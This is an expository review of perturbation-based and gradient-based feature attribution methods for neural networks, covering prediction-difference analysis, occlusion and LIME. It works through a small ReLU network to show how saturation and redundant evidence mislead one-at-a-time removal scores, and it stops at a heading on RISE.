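# Perturbation-based and piecewise-linear explanations of individual neural network predictions, and their limits

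## What does it mean to attribute one decision to its inputs?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number meant to express how much that part contributed to the output. The parts, or features, may be pixels, image patches, words or the columns of a table. A neural network can have many millions of weights, and listing them does not explain why it classified a particular photograph as "horse".

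Perturbation methods attribute a decision to its inputs by changing or removing parts of the input and recording how the output changes. Piecewise-linear methods apply to networks with a certain simple kind of neuron. Around almost every input, such a network is exactly a linear function, so one can write out that function and read off its weights.

Explanations are useful in practice because a network can be right for a bad reason. *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021) describes a classifier that recognised horses in a standard photograph collection with unusually high precision. It had learned to detect a copyright tag that appeared on some of the horse pictures. It would misclassify a horse without the tag and classify a car as a horse if the tag was pasted on. A high test score does not rule out this flaw if the test pictures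 carry the same tag.

### Scores, probabilities and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one number per class. In a neural network the last layer produces raw scores, the logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function then turns the logits $S_1, \dots, S_C$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{e^{S_1} + \dots + e^{S_C}}$$

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 3, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The odds of a class are its probability divided by the total probability of all the other classes, so the odds of "cat" are 0.844 / 0.156, or about 5.4 to 1.

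The choice among these quantities matters because probabilities flatten out near 1. Raising the cat logit from 3 to 6 increases the cat's probability by about 0.147, but raising it by another 3 adds less than 0.009. The odds grow about twentyfold both times.

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) shows how an attribution can change when it scores the probability instead of the logit. In a two-class model whose logit is $x_1 + x_2$, the probability is 0.5 when both features are 0. When $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 0$, the probability is practically 1, and $x_1$ gets credit for the whole increase of 0.5. When both features are 100, the probability is still practically 1, so they must share the same 0.5 and each gets 0.25, although $x_1$ adds as much to the logit as before. Scoring the logit avoids this by giving each feature 100.

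Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits for another reason. They were generating images to suit a class and wanted to study that class alone, but the probability of "cat" can be raised just by lowering the logit of "dog". However, a feature that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect on the probabilities, and an explanation of one logit would still give it credit. Shrikumar's group dealt with this by subtracting from each weight its average over the classes.

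Layers of neurons compute the logits. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the result through an activation function. One of the simplest activation functions, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Its slope is 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$. The slope is undefined at zero, but by convention it is usually taken to be 0 there, as *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) notes.

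The gradient of a logit with respect to the input lists one slope per feature. Entry $i$, written $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, is the rate at which the logit rises as feature $i$ increases and the other features stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues used these slopes to explain predictions on images. They started from a linear score, $w \cdot x + b$, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network's score is not linear, but its gradient at a given image gives the weights of the best linear approximation near that image. (For a ReLU network, the approximation is exact near almost every input and is called the local linear model.) They took the largest absolute slope across each pixel's colour channels and displayed the results as a picture, called a saliency map.

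More generally, an attribution for class $c$ is a list $R_1, \dots, R_N$ with one number for each of the $N$ features. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual way to show an attribution for an image, which is a heat map. The numbers are arranged in the shape of the image and coloured red where a feature raises the output and blue where it lowers it. Simonyan's saliency maps use absolute values, so they cannot show this difference.

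*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives an example that doesn't involve images, attributing a model's prediction for a passenger on the Titanic. The model's predicted chance of survival is 32% without any details about the passenger and 67% for this passenger. Being female accounts for the whole rise, while travelling third class counts against her and being an adult counts slightly against her. These contributions describe the model's prediction and don't establish whether a first-class ticket would have saved her.

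### Two questions about one feature

Suppose an attribution gives some pixel a large number. People often run together two things this could mean:

- The output would change quickly if the pixel moved slightly. Call this the small-move question.
- The output would be very different if the pixel's value were unknown. Call this the removal question.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model of an investor's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. The small-move answers are the slopes, 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks far more important. But if the investor put 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second, removing the first lowers the final capital by 10,500, while removing the second lowers it by 1,000. The slopes are useful for deciding where to put the next euro, and the drops for explaining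 where the capital came from.

In a linear model one can get from one answer to the other by multiplying the slope by the feature's value. For a curved or kinked function the relation is looser. If removal means setting feature $i$ to zero, Ancona and colleagues show that

$$S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) \;=\; x_i \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } \alpha x_i} d\alpha$$

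The right-hand side is the feature's value times the average slope between zero and that value. The gradient is the slope at that value only, so it can be a very poor guide to the average if the slope changes in between.

The slope of the output with respect to a feature can be zero even when the prediction depends on that feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so a small change in $x$ has no effect, but setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. They treat the zero attribution as a defect, and require any attribution method to give a feature some credit when changing that feature alone changes the prediction. This requirement is reasonable if the user wants to know what removing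 the feature would do, but zero is the correct answer if the user wants to know the effect of a small change.

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make the same distinction with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers, which the network classifies correctly. A gradient map marks the pixels one would change to make the picture look more or less like a rooster. They argue that these would include the flowers, since altering them could uncover more of the bird. The flowers are certainly not why the network answered "rooster", which Samek and colleagues attribute to the red comb and wattle. They infer the point about the flowers from the definition of a gradient and do not measure it, but the reasoning applies to any partly hidden object.

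Perturbation methods mostly address the removal question, though a very small perturbation just estimates the slope. The local linear model addresses the small-move question, and its answer is exact for a ReLU network. Terminology varies between papers. Ancona and colleagues call small-move attributions "local" and removal attributions "global", while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses "local" for any attribution of a single prediction, which covers both.

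The removal question must also specify what replaces the missing value, because a network built for a fixed number of inputs needs a value for each one. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image, on the grounds that people assign blame by imagining the cause absent. Another option is to average the prediction over other values the feature might have had. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trace this approach to work from 2008, and prediction-difference analysis is based on it. Different replacement rules can give different answers about the same pixel.

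The families also differ in how much access to the model they need. A perturbation method only has to send inputs to the model and read the outputs, so it works on a model behind a company's web interface and, as Ivanovs and colleagues point out, on almost any other type of model. Writing out a local linear model normally requires the weights, as does computing a gradient by backpropagation, the standard procedure that passes slopes back from the output to the input. But perturbation methods take longer. Ancona and colleagues note that every perturbation requires a new run of the network, which can add up to hours for a single image, while a gradient takes one run forward and one back.

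### Faithful, plausible, stable

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it agrees with what the network computes, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating the two and used a hypothetical system to show the harm. The system explains a text model with a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model only when the map looks sensible, so they make better decisions. The map is useful and often plausible, but it is unfaithful because it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

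The horse classifier shows the reverse, since a heat map that highlighted the copyright tag would be faithful but look absurd to anyone expecting it to highlight the horse. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because a person who could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They would also rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than whether it is faithful. They think the yes-or-no question is pointless because an explanation is an approximation that leaves things out, so for any method somebody will find an input where it goes wrong.

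Whether an attribution is faithful depends on what it is meant to describe. The slope of 0 in Sundararajan's example exactly describes the function near $x = 2$, but it badly misleads anyone who reads it as the effect of removing $x$. Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey of the field that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a heat map is meaningful only together with the assumptions behind it. Their conclusion clearly holds for the two questions above.

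Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, the random seed or a setting changes slightly. An unstable explanation can still be faithful. Inferring otherwise relies on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg spell out, that on similar inputs a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. This assumption is doubtful for ReLU networks, because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input crosses zero. Two nearly identical images on either side of that jump can have nearly identical logits but quite different gradients, so an explanation that reports both gradients exactly will be unstable. Stability is also not enough on its own, since a method that returned the same heat map for every image would be perfectly stable but worthless.

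### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the difficulties with these methods already show up in a network with two features and two hidden neurons:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

Both neurons sum the features with weight 1, but the first has a bias of 0 and the second a bias of −1. The network's output, which serves as a logit, is the first neuron's output minus the second's. When neither feature is negative, $g$ equals $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, so the output rises with the sum up to 1 and then stays there. One can think of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as two pieces of evidence for the same class, with a cap on how much evidence counts.

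Two inputs are worth remembering.

| Input | $x_1 + x_2$ | $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ | $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | Output $g$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A = (0.4, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B = (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At A the sum is below the cap, so the output equals the sum. At B the sum is twice the cap. Either feature alone would suffice, since the output is 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is called saturation, where the output no longer responds to a feature because other features already suffice.

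The example is adapted from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which presents the attribution method DeepLIFT. Their network has only one hidden neuron, $\text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, and outputs 1 minus that neuron's value. This output equals $g$ whenever the features are non-negative. They argue that perturbation methods and gradient methods can both underrate features at the same point, (1, 1).

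The puzzle is older than DeepLIFT. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate it with a person who knows some logic and has to give the value of "1 OR 1". If the first 1 is hidden, the person still answers 1, so the first value seems not to matter. The same happens if only the second is hidden. Judged one at a time, both values are irrelevant to the answer, even though it could only have come from them.

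## How does prediction-difference analysis score a feature?

Prediction-difference analysis measures the effect of removing one feature at a time. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced it in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008) for any classifier that outputs probabilities. The score for feature $i$ compares $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of class $c$ given the whole input, with $p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})$, its probability when the value of feature $i$ is unknown. The feature is evidence for the class if removing it makes the class less likely, and evidence against the class if removing it makes the class more likely.

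One run of the classifier gives the first probability. The second is harder to get, because a classifier trained on ten columns needs ten values. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, who adapted the method to image networks, list three ways around this that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed:

- Mark the feature as unknown. Few classifiers allow this.
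- Retrain the classifier without the feature. Nobody can do this for every pixel of an image, and the retrained classifier may rely on the other features in ways the original never did.
- Simulate ignorance by averaging the classifier's answers over the values the feature might have had. Statisticians call this marginalising the feature.

The third way is the one that people use. In symbols,

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{v} p(x_i = v \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}, x_i = v)$$

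The method substitutes each possible value $v$ for feature $i$ and averages the classifier's predictions, weighting each by the probability of $v$ given all the other features. Estimating these weights would require a model of how each feature depends on all the others. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko avoided this by assuming that feature $i$ is independent of the others, which let them replace the conditional probability with $p(x_i = v)$, the frequency of $v$ in the data.

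The assumption can change the answer a lot. Suppose a classifier gives a homeowner applying for a loan a 0.9 probability of repaying, and would give 0.5 if the same applicant did not own a home. If 60% of people in the data own homes, the average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. But if the applicant is 19, and only 5% of 19-year-olds own homes, the correctly weighted average is 0.52. Home ownership then looks like much stronger evidence, because it is rare at that age.

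### Measuring the difference in bits

Zintgraf and colleagues compare the two probabilities with a measure from the 2008 work, the weight of evidence:

$$\text{WE}_i = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} \;-\; \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})}{1 - p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})}$$

This is the change in the base-2 logarithm of the odds. A score of 1 bit means that knowing the feature doubles the odds of the class, and a score of −1 means that it halves them. One could also subtract the probabilities themselves or their logarithms, and the three scales disagree about which of two falls is larger:

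| Fall in probability | Plain difference | Difference of $\log_2$ probabilities | Weight of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.58 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 0.999 to 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.013 bits | 3.33 bits |

Only the weight of evidence ranks the second fall above the first. In the second fall, the classifier's estimated chance of being wrong grows tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. This divides the odds by about ten but lowers the probability by only 0.009. With two classes, the log-odds is the difference between the two logits (divided by $\ln 2$ to give bits), so the score avoids the flattening of probabilities near 1. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which sorts removal-based methods into one framework, treats the weight of evidence as an ordinary prediction difference with log-odds in place of probabilities.

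On this scale, when the classifier is very confident, one unusual replacement value out of ten can supply most of a feature's score, because the method averages probabilities before taking the odds. Suppose the classifier gives 0.999 for the original input, and nine of ten replacement values leave that probability unchanged while the tenth lowers it to 0.5. The average is about 0.949, which makes the score 5.7 bits. Averaging the log-odds instead would give 1.0 bit.

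The odds are infinite at probability 1, and their logarithm is undefined at probability 0. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore apply the Laplace correction, which replaces every probability $p$ with $(pN + 1)/(N + K)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $K$ the number of classes. The correction matters when there are many classes. With a million training images and 1,000 classes, a probability of 1 becomes odds of only about 1,000 to 1. The fall from 0.999 to 0.99 then scores 2.47 bits instead of 3.33, while the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 still scores 2.57, which reverses their ranking in the table.

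*PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) argues for subtracting log-probabilities rather than log-odds. If two groups of features are independent given the class and the remaining features, each group supplies its own evidence for the class, so a measure of their interaction should be zero. The paper shows that this holds for log-probabilities, provided one draws the replacement values for the two groups separately, but not for log-odds or plain probabilities. This is a good reason to prefer log-probabilities when measuring interactions, but it is less compelling when scoring a single feature of a confident prediction, because the log-probability barely changes even when the chance of error rises tenfold.

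Blücher and colleagues also calibrate the classifier before scoring features, multiplying all its logits by one constant so that its confidence better matches how often it is right. Any score in bits relies on the classifier's probabilities being accurate. If a two-class network's logits are twice as large as they should be, every replacement shifts the log-odds by twice as much as it should.

### From table columns to image patches

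An image network may take in 150,000 numbers, and hardly any of them affects the prediction on its own. Neighbouring pixels are also highly correlated, so the assumption that features are independent is very crude. Zintgraf and colleagues made three additions to the method.

They first drew each pixel's replacement from the values that fit its surroundings, rather than from all the values that occur in the data. This is practical because a pixel depends mostly on a small neighbourhood, and that dependence is much the same everywhere in the image. One statistical model of small patches can therefore be used at every position. They used a multivariate normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve.

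Under this conditional sampling, a feature gets a large score only if the network responds to it and it is hard to predict from its neighbours. If a patch of sky is easy to predict from the sky around it, the replacements look like the original and the patch scores near zero, even if the network relies on it. Zintgraf and colleagues count this as an advantage, since such pixels are redundant. Researchers disagree more widely about whether replacements should respect these dependencies at all, but when they do, a low score can mean either that the network does not respond to the feature or that the feature is predictable from its neighbours.

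The second addition is to remove square patches of connected pixels, on the expectation that a network will shrug off the loss of a single pixel. The patches overlap, and a pixel's final score is the average over all the patches that contained it. The full procedure takes an inner patch of $k \times k$ pixels, an outer patch of $l \times l$ pixels with $l > k$, and a number of samples $S$:

1. Classify the original image and record the probability of the class of interest.
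2. Choose a position for the inner patch and place the outer patch around it.
3. Draw new contents for the inner patch, given the pixels of the outer patch that surround it, and classify the altered image. Do this $S$ times and average the probabilities.
4. Compute the weight of evidence from the original probability and this average. Add it to a running total for every pixel in the inner patch, and add 1 to each of those pixels' counts.
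5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every position in the image, then divide each pixel's total by its count.

The third addition extends the method to neurons inside the network. Let $h$ be the activations of one layer and $z(h)$ the value of a neuron in a later layer. The score of unit $i$ is the activation difference, which is $z(h)$ minus the average of $z$ over the values that $h_i$ might have had given the other units. The score uses a plain difference instead of odds because $z$ is not a probability. Applying the same subtraction to image patches instead of hidden units gives a map of the parts of a picture that activate a given neuron.

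### The experiments

Zintgraf and colleagues tested the method on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, using three pretrained networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and the 16-layer VGG network). Their standard settings were $k = 10$ and $S = 10$, usually with $l = 14$. Taking more samples made no significant difference. An image 224 pixels wide has 215 × 215 positions for the inner patch, so taking ten samples at each position requires about 462,000 runs of the network. On a graphics processor, one image took an average of 20 minutes for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG.

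One comparison of conditional and marginal sampling mapped feature relevance for GoogLeNet's correct classifications of an ostrich and a saxophone. Marginal sampling replaced each patch with the same region from other photographs. Its maps spread further, and the saxophone map marked pixels that were easy to predict from the surrounding ones. The conditional maps stayed closer to the object. Conditional sampling should produce tighter maps by construction, so they don't show that the network ignored the rest of the picture.

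In tests of different patch sizes, removing a single pixel unexpectedly had a measurable effect on the classification. With patches that small, it was hard to make sense of which pixels counted for the class and which against, and very large patches gave blurry results.

Comparing logits with softmax outputs was probably the most instructive of their experiments. For a photograph of elephants, AlexNet's three highest-scoring classes were three kinds of elephant. The maps for the three logits looked alike, because the same features identify any elephant. The maps for the three probabilities differed, and highlighted the ears as evidence for one kind over the others. The logit is therefore more useful for explaining why the network predicted an elephant at all, while the probability helps explain why it predicted this particular kind.

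Other readings of the maps are more speculative. GoogLeNet recognised a cockatoo by its face, while parts of the body counted against "cockatoo". Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the body counted as evidence for the network's second-ranked class, white wolf. VGG relied heavily on the basket of a hot-air balloon, and its second-ranked class was "parachute", so they presume that it had learned to tell the two apart by the square basket. In GoogLeNet's middle layers, one group of neurons responded mostly to animals' eyes and another mostly to the background. These are plausible guesses, but Zintgraf and colleagues did not test the one about the basket by, for example, pasting baskets under parachutes.

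Nearly all of this evidence consists of pictures that the researchers chose themselves. They picked the main-text examples from a small set to show a range of behaviour, and they describe these examples as representative. An appendix adds 34 random images, shown beside the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. Random selection guards against cherry-picking, but readers must still judge the maps by eye, and a map can look sensible without being faithful. Blücher and colleagues later remarked that no earlier study of the method had tested its limits in a well-controlled setting.

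In their medical experiment, Zintgraf and colleagues used logistic regression, a linear model of the log-odds, rather than a neural network. They trained it to separate brain scans of HIV patients from those of healthy people, and it was right 69.3% of the time on a balanced set of 70 scans from each group. Their prediction-difference maps were less scattered than the usual plot of the classifier's weights and, unlike the weights, differed from patient to patient.

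For a linear model, replacing a patch changes the log-odds by the sum, over its voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels), of each weight times the difference between the patient's value and the replacement. The resulting map is therefore roughly the weights multiplied by how unusual this patient's voxels are, smoothed over patches. This adds useful information about the patient that a plot of the weights lacks. But much of the map's tidier look comes from the smoothing, so it isn't evidence that the map is more faithful. Zintgraf and colleagues claim no medical validity for these results.

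The first variants of the method were partly attempts to reduce its running time, since an hour per picture is a serious obstacle. Seo, Oh and Oh (2018), in *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the sliding square with superpixels, irregular regions of similar colour that tend to follow the outlines of objects. They divided the image into 2 regions, then 4, 8, 16 and 32, and removed each region once. This required 62 altered images instead of several hundred thousand and took about 5 seconds. They removed a region by filling it with random colours resembling the background, which they estimated from regions along the image's edge. They then set negative scores to zero and averaged the five maps.

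In a photograph of two dogs of different breeds, erasing the Samoyed lowered the probability of "Samoyed" from 70.63% to 0.01%, while erasing the other dog or the grass had little effect. Seo and colleagues also measured how well each method's map covered the object in 100 ImageNet pictures, each showing a single object on a white background. Their method did best overall, but this only tests whether the map looks right. A faithful map of the horse classifier that had learned to detect a copyright tag would score poorly, because it would highlight the tag instead of the horse. A white background also favours a method that paints over regions in the background's colour. Seo and colleagues were open about wanting visually pleasing maps, which they expected to increase trust, but they left the user studies for later.

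### Redundant evidence

All these versions remove one feature or region at a time, so they can miss features that would each have been enough to produce the output. For example, the small network $g$ outputs the sum of its features, capped at 1, when they are non-negative. At input B = (1, 1) the output is 1. Setting $x_1$ to 0 gives $g(0, 1) = 1$, so $x_1$ scores 1 − 1 = 0. Setting $x_2$ to 0 gives $g(1, 0) = 1$, so $x_2$ also scores 0. Averaging over replacement values doesn't help, since any non-negative value leaves the output at 1. Changing the scale doesn't help either, because the difference between two equal outputs is 0 on any scale.

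At A = (0.4, 0.3), below the cap, the same procedure scores the features 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to the output of 0.7. At B both scores are 0, although setting both features to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Each zero correctly measures the effect of removing that feature alone, but it doesn't mean that the feature contributed nothing.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko, whose "1 OR 1" puzzle illustrates this weakness, called one-at-a-time removal "myopic" in 2010. Kononenko had co-written the 2008 method they were criticising. They proposed removing features in every possible combination instead, which takes much more computation. According to the description of the R package *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, which offers both methods, the 2008 method "might miss explanations expressed redundantly in the model".

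Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, tested image networks for the problem. They cut a zebra's head out of one copy of a photograph of two zebras and parts of a body out of other copies, then ran the images through five networks. The probability of "zebra" hardly changed. AlexNet and Inception V3 stayed at 0.9999 throughout, and VGG fell from 0.9999 to 0.9995 without the head.

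Part of this flatness comes from the scale, because Gu and Tresp subtracted plain probabilities. VGG's probability fell by only 0.0004, but that lowers the odds from about 10,000 to 1 to about 2,000 to 1, a drop of roughly 2.3 bits before any Laplace correction. Gu and Tresp also repeated the test with logits and report that the saturation persisted in some networks, including Inception V3 and ResNet. In DenseNet, removing part of a zebra's body raised the probability from 0.9805 to 0.9900, so that part counts as evidence against "zebra" on any of the three scales.

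Their remedy, contextual prediction-difference analysis, keeps one feature and removes all the others. Let $f(x_j)$ be the output when only feature $j$ is known. The drop $f(x) - f(x_j)$ is then the joint contribution of all the other features, and each of them gets an equal share of it. With $n$ features, the score of feature $i$ is the sum of its shares:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \big( f(x) - f(x_j) \big)$$

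Gu and Tresp illustrate this with $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ at (1, 1, 0), setting unknown features to 0. The output stays at 1 as long as $x_1$ or $x_2$ is kept. Keeping only $x_3$ lowers the output by 1, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each assigned half of that drop. Plain removal gives all three features a score of 0.

The formula is less of a cure than this example suggests. It amounts to $f(x)$ minus the average output that the other features produce alone, so it ranks features by what each of them achieves alone, as Gu and Tresp acknowledge. Working through a few more cases shows where that goes wrong:

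| Function and input | Plain removal | Contextual version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\max(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ at (1, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ at (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| $g(x_1, x_2)$ at B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$, ignoring $x_3$, at (1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

If each feature would suffice alone, the contextual scores are again all zero. With two features, the contextual version is identical to plain removal, so it does not help with B. It does worse in the last row, where the output requires both $x_1$ and $x_2$. Plain removal scores the features correctly there, but the contextual version gives the irrelevant $x_3$ as much credit as the two features that matter.

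For images, Gu and Tresp cut out a patch, enlarge it to the network's full input size and classify it without sampling. The network must be able to recognise an enlarged fragment, and they say the method is unsuitable for networks trained on centred objects such as handwritten digits. Each explanation for VGG takes 43 seconds, compared with 87 minutes for the original method on the same hardware.

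They also tested the maps' accuracy on 1,000 images by covering the highest-scoring point of each map with a greyish 9 × 9 patch of the mean colour and measuring the fall in the log-odds. Their maps did better than both the original method and LIME, which fits a simple model to many altered copies of the image. This is some evidence that the maps find influential spots, but the test removes one small patch at a time, and their own zebra example shows that this measurement is unreliable.

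More recent work by Blücher and colleagues keeps the one-at-a-time score as each feature's main effect and adds a joint effect for pairs of features. The joint effect is the effect of removing both features together minus their two main effects. At B, both main effects are 0 and removing both features lowers the output by 1, so the joint effect is 1. The joint effect shows that the output depends on the pair, which the main effects alone do not.

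Users can't tell from a joint effect what kind of dependence it reflects. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares a feature's effect in context, which is the usual removal score, with its standalone effect, the change from adding the feature to an input taken from other data. If that other input is (0, 0), then $x_1$ at B has an effect of 0 in context and a standalone effect of 1. Since $x_2$ alone accounts for the whole difference, Oh's rules label $x_1$ "redundant". They label a feature "inactive" if it has no effect in either setting, and "gated" if an unmet condition elsewhere has switched it off. On functions with known answers, the rules correctly identified redundant and gated features about three times in four, while interaction values alone could not distinguish the two. The rules worked about as well with Shapley-type scores, so the benefit comes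 more from comparing the effects than from Oh's way of estimating them.

Oh's experiments on real data used eight tabular datasets and no images. The method also gives only a label and a pair of effects for each feature. At B, it would show that $x_1$ and $x_2$ can substitute for each other, but not how to divide the output of 1 between them.

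## How do other perturbation methods turn many altered inputs into one explanation?

There are about a million ways to choose which features to remove from an input with 20 features. A method that removes features in groups therefore has far more outputs to combine than prediction-difference analysis does, and has to reduce them to one score per feature or to one region of an image.

*Explaining by Removing*, by Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, describes 26 existing methods by three choices:

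- The replacement rule, which is what goes in the place of a removed feature.
- The model behaviour, which is the number to record. It may be a class's probability, its logit, or the network's error on the true label.
- The summary, which is the calculation that turns the recorded numbers into an explanation.

The choices are independent, and the paper's experiments combine them into more than 60 new methods. The methods below all record the network's output for one class, so they differ in their replacement rules and, above all, in their summaries. (Every replacement rule risks producing off-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the network was trained on.)

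Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $u(S)$ be the output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the replacement rule fills in the rest. There are $2^d$ possible sets $S$. For the small network $g$ at input B = (1, 1), with 0 as the replacement, there are only four:

| Features kept | Altered input | Output $u(S)$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | (1, 0) | 1 |
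| $x_2$ only | (0, 1) | 1 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1 |

One-at-a-time removal never uses the top row, the only row where the output differs. All the other methods here use it or can use it.

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), wanted to know whether an image classifier recognises the object itself or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. If $W$ is the set of pixels under the square, the score for that position is

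$$a_W = u(D) - u(D \setminus W)$$

They also recorded the activity of groups of neurons inside the network. This activity dropped sharply when the square covered the part of the image that excited those neurons. Ivanovs and colleagues trace research on perturbation-based explanations back to this study.

Occlusion differs from prediction-difference analysis only in how it replaces each patch. It uses a fixed grey rather than averaging over sampled patches, so each position needs one run of the network instead of ten.

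At B, occluding one feature at a time again gives (0, 0). A square large enough to cover both features would lower the output from 1 to 0, but it would give both the same score even if only one mattered. The size of the square therefore determines which redundant evidence the method can detect, and a larger square gives a coarser map.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the network on altered copies of one input. Their method is called LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and works as follows:

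1. Divide the input into features that a person can understand, such as words or superpixels.
2. Draw random masks. For each mask, grey out the removed superpixels (or delete the removed words) and run the network.
3. Give each altered input a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, $\pi = \exp(-\text{distance}^2/\sigma^2)$.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, using at most $K$ features.

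Without the limit on the number of features, the fit solves

$$\min_{b_0, \dots, b_d} \; \sum_{S} \pi(S) \Big( u(S) - b_0 - \sum_{i \in S} b_i \Big)^2$$

The explanation is the list of slopes $b_1, \dots, b_d$. Each slope estimates how much the output rises when its feature is present.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. These counts come from the data rather than from LIME, so they independently support the explanation, though they don't show how heavily the classifier relied on the word.

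At B, an equally weighted linear fit over the four masks has slopes of 0.5 and 0.5 and an intercept of 0.25. It predicts 0.25 with neither feature, 0.75 with either one and 1.25 with both, while the network outputs 0, 1 and 1. The surrogate is off by 0.25 on every mask, including the unaltered input. No linear model could fit all four outputs, because each feature adds 1 on its own and nothing when the other is present.

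LIME's distance weights change the slopes. Suppose that removing a feature multiplies the weight of an altered input by $q$. The slopes at B then work out as

$$b_1 = b_2 = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

Equal weights ($q = 1$) give slopes of 0.5, and $q = 0.25$ gives slopes of 0.2. As $q$ approaches 0, the slopes approach 0, the value occlusion gives. The explanation can therefore range from "both features matter equally" to "neither matters", depending on the width $\sigma$ that the user chooses.

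*Explaining by Removing* proves a more general version of this. If only the original input and the inputs with one feature removed have any weight, the slopes equal the one-at-a-time removal scores. If all masks have equal weight, the slopes are the Banzhaf values from voting theory. A feature's Banzhaf value is the average effect of adding it, over every combination of the other features.

LIME estimates how a prediction changes when superpixels are removed, whereas a gradient measures how it responds to very small changes in the input. The word "local" in LIME's name can therefore mislead. A photograph with half its superpixels greyed out is far from the original, and even with a narrow kernel, LIME compares intact superpixels with grey ones.

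Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a surrogate built on superpixels cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is not located in any one superpixel. They also acknowledge that a linear surrogate may fail when the network is highly non-linear even near the input, and they suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits its own samples. At B, the equally weighted fit accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the four outputs, so a user who saw this figure would know that the surrogate leaves something out.

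### RISE

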